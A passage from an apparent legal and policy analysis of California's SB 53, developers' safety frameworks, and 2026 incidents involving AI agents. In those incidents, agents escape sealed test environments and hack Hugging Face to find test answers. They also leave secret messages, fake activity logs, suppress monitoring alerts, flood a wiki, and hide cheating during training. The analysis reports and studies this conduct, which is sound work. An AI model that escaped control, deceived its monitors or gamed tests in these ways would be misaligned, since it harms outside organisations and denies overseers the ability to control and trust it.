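A similar argument arose in July, after the Hugging Face attack. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said an OpenAI model in internal use seemed to have reached "critical", the highest cyber level in the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to have certain safeguards in place at that level before it continued development. If Calvin and Johnston were right, a self-written promise restricted OpenAI at a stage that most governments' powers to block a model do not cover. OpenAI could have avoided that restriction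 by not making the promise.

### One framework for the law and another for everything else

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and included internal practices beyond what the law requires.

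Anthropic had separated its documents earlier, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy just before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, the compliance document defines levels of risk but doesn't commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level, while the voluntary policy contains the detailed promises. In the Midas Project's view, the law enforces only the vague compliance document.

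That may underestimate the law. The legislature defined a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Both the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy fit this description fairly well. Bonta could argue that a company's framework includes every such document it has adopted, whatever the company calls it. A developer would reply that the act requires "a" framework and that the company has clearly identified which document that is. No court has settled the point. Even if the developer won, it could not mislead the public about its voluntary policy, because the ban on false statements covers everything it says about managing catastrophic risk.

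OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September the Midas Project made a new accusation, pointing out that OpenAI had not published a tier in any of these categories for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity.

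This accusation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for the tiers in the published reports. It also creates a problem for OpenAI over loss of control, a risk that the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. If OpenAI rated that risk but left the result out of its transparency report, it seems to have broken the duty to summarise its assessments. If it never rated the risk, it seems to have broken its own framework. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its other tests amount to the same assessment under a different name.

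The omission on harmful manipulation may matter less in California, because SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk and most manipulation would not meet the law's definition of that. OpenAI wrote the document for European rules as well, so a court might have to separate the promises that California can enforce from those it can't.

### Does the law reward promising less?

Developers have a reason to keep binding frameworks vague, because the attorney general can enforce any precise commitment in them. A cautious company lawyer will therefore prefer words such as "may", "generally" and "appropriate". xAI's case shows how a precise commitment can embarrass a company. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, Gallagher reports. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply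 to a coding model. If it had promised only to "monitor honesty", nobody could have identified a breach.

Google's dispute with the Midas Project was over vaguer wording. Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said its earlier evaluations applied, and later said it had done additional ones. The same dispute could arise under SB 53, because each developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

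In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety requirements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause as they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

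Gallagher recounts two reasons Anthropic's leaders gave for the rewrite. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put enormous pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

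Karnofsky's point is a serious problem for any law that enforces thresholds companies write themselves. If a test result above a certain level would force a company to stop work for months, the people who design and interpret the test have a strong reason to find that the model falls below it. A legal penalty adds to that pressure. A looser promise might therefore produce more honest measurements, but it also lets the company continue when those measurements show danger.

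SB 53 probably did not cause these retreats. Kaplan blamed competition, and two critics of such policies, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop them once they became inconvenient. The Responsible Scaling Policy was also not the document Anthropic had published to comply with the law. The separate compliance framework is better evidence of how SB 53 affects what companies promise, because Anthropic wrote it for the law and, according to Gallagher, put less in it.

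But the law failed to prevent the retreats. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it told legislators that without the bill, competition could increasingly push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 would give every developer the same duties, so none would lose business by being open. But the act equalises only the duty to publish and follow a framework, not the promises in it, so a developer with a strict framework can still lose customers to a rival with a lax one.

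At the current level of fines, a developer saves little by promising less. Suppose it makes ten specific promises for each of ten releases a year and accidentally breaks five of the hundred. If it has a 50% chance of paying $1 million for each breach, it expects to pay $2.5 million a year, which a company with $40 billion in revenue could easily afford. If California raised the maximum to $1.2 billion and courts imposed it in full, the expected cost would be $3 billion a year, and the company's lawyers would surely remove every promise they could.

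California therefore cannot fix the weak penalty just by increasing it. Unless the law also set a minimum for what a framework must contain, a larger fine would make developers more careful to keep their promises but more reluctant to make them. Gallagher suggests following company accounting, where a specialist private body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also reports the contrary view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for officials to know which standards are best. Both agree that legislators should not write the technical details.

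Some developers still promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new safety reviews, a ban on live internet access during frontier training, and a decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's standards. But the announcement came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and two days after California sued OpenAI. The attack and the lawsuit explain the change at least as well as SB 53 does. The restrictions will be easier to enforce if OpenAI writes them into the framework SB 53 requires than if they remain in a blog post.

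### Free-speech limits on compulsory statements

Developers could also challenge the disclosure duties in court under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts usually accept a rule that requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. They are much more suspicious of laws that make a company give its opinion on a disputed subject.

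*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the most relevant warning for California. X, Elon Musk's social network, challenged a state law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation, among other categories. X argued that the state was forcing it to take positions on controversial questions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce it.

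The same court had reached a similar result a few weeks earlier in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), on a California law requiring online businesses to report whether their services could expose children to harmful content. That requirement looks more like SB 53, since both involve a company's assessment of risks from its own product. A developer could argue that the chance of a model evading human control is a controversial scientific question, and that California cannot force it to publish an answer.

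California can reasonably reply that SB 53 does not require a developer to judge anyone's lawful speech, which was the difficulty in both earlier cases. The act mostly requires a developer to describe its own procedures and test results, and lets the developer choose the thresholds and vocabulary. That flexibility makes the frameworks weak as safety rules, but it also makes them easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge. The duty to follow a framework is even easier to defend, because it regulates what a company does. If a court struck down one provision, the act's severability clause would preserve the others that can work without it.

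Another of Musk's companies, the AI developer xAI, has challenged California's AB 2013. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is unconstitutionally vague, according to Mondaq, a legal-news site. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, so developers still had to comply.

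AB 2013 should be easier to defend against the free-speech claim than SB 53, because the source of a dataset is a matter of fact. But a developer's answer is hard to check because, as Shen and colleagues explain, nobody can tell by questioning a finished model whether the people whose data went into it had agreed. If California wants stricter rules on catastrophic risk that also survive a First Amendment challenge, it would probably do better to make developers run particular tests and publish the results than to make them give an opinion of how dangerous their models are.

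## What happened when the laws met the AI incidents of 2026?

SB 53 had been in effect for just over six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. The public learned of it first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI. Over the next two months, developers and outside researchers revealed a series of similar incidents, and the law apparently required none of those disclosures.

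### The attack and its discovery

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had entered part of the company's production network and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and notified law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI took several more days to find out. On 19 July, a security alert about unusual activity on its own network led staff to a group of agents taking a cybersecurity test, and on 20 July they connected those agents to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the company made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

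The test measured how well models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking and had put the agents in an environment without internet access. The agents got out and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model for internal use only, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

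Agents in training began leaving each other messages on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so the company repaired the affected system and resumed testing.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

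Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. To meet it, an incident must be one of the four types of critical safety incident listed in SB 53. Three of the four require actual harm, which makes them easy to apply.

| Type of incident | What happened at Hugging Face | Reportable? |
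|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without human supervision, but far less harm than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there was no death or injury | No |
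| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some conditions probably met, others doubtful | Disputed |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the fourth type soon after the attack. They thought each condition was uncertain and that the duty to report therefore arguably did not apply.

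The first condition is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that made this condition much easier to meet. Mission Local reports that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique against whoever relies on it, but the investigation came out 16 days after Snow gave his answer.

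The law's exclusion for tests covers deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that this covered an unexpected attack on a real company. The exclusion fits another case in KQED's article much better. An early Mythos model got out of a sealed environment because a researcher at Anthropic's test had dared it to try. The exclusion cannot apply to what OpenAI's agents did in May, because they were in training then, not taking a test.

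Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet. The attack caused limited financial loss, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But evading a developer's control is one of the three kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" about possible loss of control. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but a court could reasonably have disagreed.

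A developer has to make this judgement within 15 days of discovering an incident, often before it understands what happened. Arnold and Llerena object that deciding whether these conditions are met requires the information that incident reports are supposed to produce. When the answer is unclear, a developer that prefers not to report can tell itself that at least one condition is not met.

Being unreleased did not exempt the main model from the reporting duty. AGORA's copy of the statute applies the duty to any of a developer's frontier models, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The attack fell outside the duty because it did not cause the harm the statute requires, and perhaps also because it did not meet the catastrophic-risk condition.

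The definition became this narrow late in the bill's passage. The California Legislature's September 2025 analysis lists an amendment that limited some types of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so the same attack would raise the same doubts there once their laws take effect. Their 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but it applies only to reportable incidents.

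### What a report would have told the state

If the attack had been reportable, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the attack, its report would have been due by 4 August. The report would have had to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services would have kept the report confidential. By 4 August, a fuller account had been public on OpenAI's website for two weeks.

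An earlier report would have been much more useful. If the law had required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in late May, the state would have heard by mid-June, nearly a month before the attack. The office could not have ordered the company to stop, but officials could have asked what the agents were doing and whether anyone senior knew. Writing the report might also have alerted the managers who later restarted the tests to the problem.

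Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. To limit the burden, they would let developers send a brief notice first and the details after dealing with the emergency. They also want agencies to have the power to refine the rules and investigate, since officials often won't know which details they need until something serious has happened.

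### Legislators' doubts and the office's defence

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the threshold for an incident report when the law passed.

That does not show that developers were breaking the law, because a developer that complies files nothing if no incident meets the threshold. The state's first yearly summary of incidents, due from January 2027, may not settle the matter either, because it will cover only the reports that the office has reviewed. A total of zero could mean that no incident met the threshold or that developers ignored their duty to report.

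A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, since a hack of a frontier developer's payroll system reveals nothing about catastrophic risk, and many such reports could make the important ones harder to find. But in this case the developer's own models did the hacking, without instructions, after escaping from a closed environment. A narrower rule could require developers to report unauthorised attacks by their models without covering ordinary cybercrime such as password theft.

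Senator Wiener argues that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack in one of several ways. Besides its reporting duty, the bill would have required a yearly audit by an outside firm from 1 January 2026, according to the digest on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that mandatory audits could have begun to address incidents like this. An auditor who visited in June might have heard about the agents' messages, but a February visit would have come before the agents wrote them.

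Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the attack that they did not regret their opposition. Khanna said the federal government should regulate this area instead.

### The other incidents and their delays

On 20 July, a day before admitting its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a closed environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Ten days later Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that these incidents dated back to April.

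Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's admission, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). When KQED wrote about the attack in July, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI had not disclosed any comparable escape, though they may have had one without disclosing it.

In August, OpenAI also described cases of its models reaching the public internet during tests by outside organisations. One tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, had allowed internet access so that the agents could work as a real attacker would. An escape from a closed environment is more worrying because the agents have overcome a barrier that the testers meant to keep.

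OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident of spring 2026, in which its agents wrote about 17,000 posts on a German site for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers published their reconstruction of the deleted pages on 4 September, and the company acknowledged the incident the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it.

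According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company said the wiki activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. European rules have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not fit neatly into either category.

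On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of misalignment, its term for behaviour inconsistent with a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. In one case, an unreleased model in training generated instructions to ignore OpenAI and hide its cheating. This case arguably fits the opening words of SB 53's deception clause better than the Hugging Face attack, because it happened in training and involved concealment from the developer. It would still be hard to show that the model's behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

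The table gives approximate delays for the incidents with known dates.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 10–13 July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Under two weeks | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| First escapes to the internet by OpenAI's agents | Late May 2026 | August 2026 | Over two months | OpenAI |
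| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Over three months for the earliest | Anthropic |
| German wiki | Spring 2026 | 4 September 2026 | About four months | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents sharing work files online | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | About five months | OpenAI |
| OpenAI model uploading a file in order to cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About eleven months | OpenAI |

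Complexity does not explain the order of the delays very well, although the incidents differ in severity and a company may need time to understand a complicated one. The Hugging Face attack was the most complicated case, yet it reached the public fastest. An incident in which a model uploaded one file stayed secret for almost a year.

The presence of a victim better explains when OpenAI disclosed each incident. Hugging Face had noticed the attack, published it and called the police before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Once OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, it could hardly expect its role to stay secret, and it went public the next day. Nobody was watching the dormant wiki, so OpenAI could stay silent until researchers found the posts. These two cases suggest, but do not prove, that developers are slower to disclose incidents that no outsider has noticed. A legal duty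 to disclose would be most useful for those incidents, but SB 53 did not impose one.

Outsiders do not know how many incidents remain undisclosed. In a September letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not said how often its internal models exceeded their authority in the past year, and that the company's reply named no government agency it had told about the attack. In July, however, a spokesperson had told Bloomberg that OpenAI was in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI called its six September cases an initial set and not a full account. The METR and Redwood investigation covered only a short period that OpenAI had chosen.

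### Pauses and a shelved release

After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on the latest models it intended to release. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

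The new safeguards may matter more than the pause. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate comes from replaying a known attack, so it probably overstates how well the system would catch an unfamiliar one.

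On 20 September, an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause in training and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

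SB 53 did not require any of these decisions. OpenAI attributed its new safeguards to the attack and to the capabilities of the original Astra model. The shelving followed internal test results, which the company could have acted on regardless of the law. By then it also faced congressional letters, bad publicity and an investigation by California's attorney general, so outsiders cannot tell how much each pressure contributed.

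The law may have had a smaller, indirect influence. OpenAI (2026) promised in July to take its findings to its Safety and Security Committee and to the advisory group that applies its Preparedness Framework. Its duty to follow its own framework gave it a legal reason to conduct such a review. But OpenAI has not publicly cited that duty as a reason for the pause, and it had set up both bodies before SB 53 took effect.

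### OpenAI's disclosure policy

The origin of OpenAI's September disclosure policy is much clearer. The company promised it the day after researchers exposed the wiki incident, and published it as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Under it, any employee can flag a possible incident, and the safety and alignment teams investigate and decide whether to publish.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publishing reports. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that affect other companies, have no fixed deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have gone into this last group.

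Still, OpenAI's policy covers far more than SB 53 does. A model that hides a mistake from a user can qualify, even without an injury or a billion-dollar loss, and the report is public rather than confidential. The policy's main weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish and can abandon the policy at any time. The attorney general could enforce these deadlines more easily if OpenAI moved them into its safety framework.

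### OpenAI's proposals and the unchanged law

On 21 August, eleven days after the hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law, which it had once fought. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the two proposals. Developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

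These proposals fit the Hugging Face attack closely, perhaps too closely. The first probably would not cover the wiki posts, because OpenAI maintained that they were not a security incident. The quoted wording also requires the developer to monitor, but not to tell anyone what it finds. Arnold and Llerena's approach would give the state more information, because it does not depend on a threat to another organisation's secrets. But the second proposal would regulate how developers secure their models, which SB 53 mostly leaves to their own frameworks.

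The proposals came ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, too late for an easy change in 2026. Governor Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him by the end of September, including one on AI auditing, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident apparently did not change. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents to the government among the things California needed to ensure.

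Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the legislature had designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But under the statute's update procedure, the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations cover only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of California's, but the act gives it no express power to widen the list of incidents, so widening it probably requires a new statute.

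On 4 September, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the legislators behind the three state laws, asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they did not regard the agreement as a replacement for government action.

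## Can a court order what no regulator can?

A California judge can order a developer to change how it tests a model, even an unreleased one, if the state proves that the testing broke a general law. SB 53 gives no official this power. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking such an order under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI.

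### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena (a binding demand for information) on OpenAI on 30 September. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) quotes his view that developers have a legal responsibility not to "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", even while testing a model. Less than seven weeks later, he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

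The case centres on the Hugging Face attack. Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that its agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

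According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had published only 27 of these incidents. If so, OpenAI had not told the public about more than 50 of them. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that outside researchers had not found that many either. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure counts losses of control reported by OpenAI, not confirmed cyberattacks.

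OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI also denied stonewalling, saying it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

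This reply does not explain the gap between 80 and 27. Perhaps OpenAI considered the unpublished incidents too minor, but outsiders can't check that without seeing them, and Bonta says he can't check it either. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Still, the state apparently learned a number from the investigation that no disclosure law had required OpenAI to report.

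### Three ways to break the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the attorney general has to prove only one of the three. In an earlier complaint against the carmakers Hyundai and Kia, the attorney general's office cited the sections that let it sue to stop such practices. Those sections also cover a company that only proposes to engage in such a practice, so the state doesn't have to wait for another attack before it sues.

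- An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law. The attorney general can use almost any statute for this purpose.
- California's courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Some weigh the harm it causes against its usefulness, while others ask whether it offends a policy that the legislature has declared.
- A fraudulent practice is one likely to deceive members of the public. The attorney general does not have to show that the company intended to deceive, or that anyone believed the statement and lost money.

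Bonta alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. California's computer-crime statute would be an obvious basis for calling this unlawful, but most of its offences require someone to act knowingly, and OpenAI can reply that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, limits that reply. A developer sued over harm from its AI can no longer argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law leaves other defences intact, including that the developer could not have foreseen the harm. Bonta would still have to prove whatever knowledge the computer-crime statute requires. A court could therefore give more weight to what OpenAI's staff saw in late May, when agents first reached the internet, than to the attack itself.

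### Where SB 53 fits

Bonta brought neither claim under SB 53, even though a violation of the act can cost a large developer up to $1 million, compared with $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law. The accounts of his complaint by Xinhua, IBTimes UK and the Associated Press do not mention SB 53.

But SB 53 would probably be harder to use here than the Unfair Competition Law. The Office of Emergency Services had already concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk, on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and a developer's compliance with its framework. It also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can challenge any statement about testing that was likely to deceive the public, whether or not it concerned catastrophic risk.

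SB 53 could still support a case like this one. If OpenAI had skipped a safeguard that its framework promised, Bonta could call the breach an unlawful practice and ask for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, a remedy that legislators left out of SB 53. Even if legislators left it out on purpose, Bonta would probably have the better argument, because the Unfair Competition Law adds its remedies to those of other statutes unless those statutes expressly provide otherwise.

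SB 53 might also help to show that a practice is unfair. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that four nonprofits filed a separate suit on 12 November, arguing that the leading developers had violated California's policy of promoting safe frontier AI. SB 53 is good evidence that California has such a policy, but it does little to show that the policy requires developers to stop, because the legislature chose disclosure after the governor had vetoed a ban.

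### How a safety statement becomes a deception claim

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, CBS News reports in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. To win on this point, he has to identify what OpenAI said, show that an ordinary reader would take it as a statement of fact, and prove that it was false.

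OpenAI has published much of the evidence for the last step. NPR reports that after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers thought important. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

A company might reply that a blog post about safety is part of a public debate and not an advertisement. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after a Californian sued it under the Unfair Competition Law over press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court ruled against Nike four to three, holding that the state can treat a company's factual statements about its own operations as commercial speech when the company makes them to protect its sales. The US Supreme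 Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without resolving the question.

The same reasoning could apply to a system card or a safety framework, though more readily to some statements than others. A judge can compare a claim of "constant oversight" with staff rotas and monitoring logs, but could hardly disprove a claim that the company takes safety seriously, which gives developers another reason to write vaguely.

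A deception claim also might not force OpenAI to change its tests. If its only offence was to describe them falsely, it could obey an order to stop by describing them accurately. To make it change the tests, Bonta needs to prove that they were unlawful or unfair, or that they created a public nuisance.

Bonta's use of OpenAI's voluntary disclosures may lead other developers' lawyers to recommend silence. That advice would be risky, because he also holds OpenAI's lack of transparency against it. Still, the incentive to stay silent is an argument for mandatory disclosure. If every developer has to report losses of control, a company cannot keep that evidence from prosecutors by disclosing less than its rivals.

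### Public nuisance

In California, a public nuisance is a condition that harms health or interferes with people's use of property, among other things, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The attorney general must show that the defendant helped create it and that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. Courts decide what is unreasonable mainly by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct.

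Bonta argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK. Calling the testing unsafe helps him a great deal, since few people would defend carelessness. OpenAI will presumably ask the court to weigh the value of cybersecurity testing as a whole, which can show defenders what a model can do before criminals get it.

It may be harder to prove harm to the public. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. A break-in at one company looks more like a wrong against that company than against a community. Bonta therefore emphasises possible future harms, including attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but they want evidence that the harm is likely, and eighty losses of control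 would be better evidence of that than one dramatic incident.

Public nuisance claims have a mixed record against companies that sell dangerous products. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a ruling against three companies over lead paint, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that the state's nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling lawful products.

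California's case against OpenAI avoids much of this dispute because it concerns what the company's agents did during its own tests. It is more like suing a factory for leaking chemicals into a river than for selling poisonous paint. OpenAI had never sold the research model responsible for most of the attack.

### What a judge could make OpenAI do

Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to develop and test its models safely. A judge would have to be more specific, because a company can't be punished for disobeying an order it could not understand. An injunction might require OpenAI to cut test environments off from the internet, have staff watch its riskiest tests, or pay for an independent monitor who reports to the court.

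Judges lack AI engineering expertise, but they could start from OpenAI's published commitments when drafting an order. The company has said that it will ban live internet access during frontier training, and that staff must respond to the most severe alerts within 30 minutes. OpenAI made these promises in blog posts and can withdraw them whenever it likes, but an injunction would hold it to them until the court agreed to a change. Disclosure would then have helped produce a binding rule on internal testing.

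The fine for disobeying such an order is small. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a company that intentionally violates an injunction faces up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $2.2 million. A judge can also hold the company or its officers in contempt, which its managers would probably fear more.

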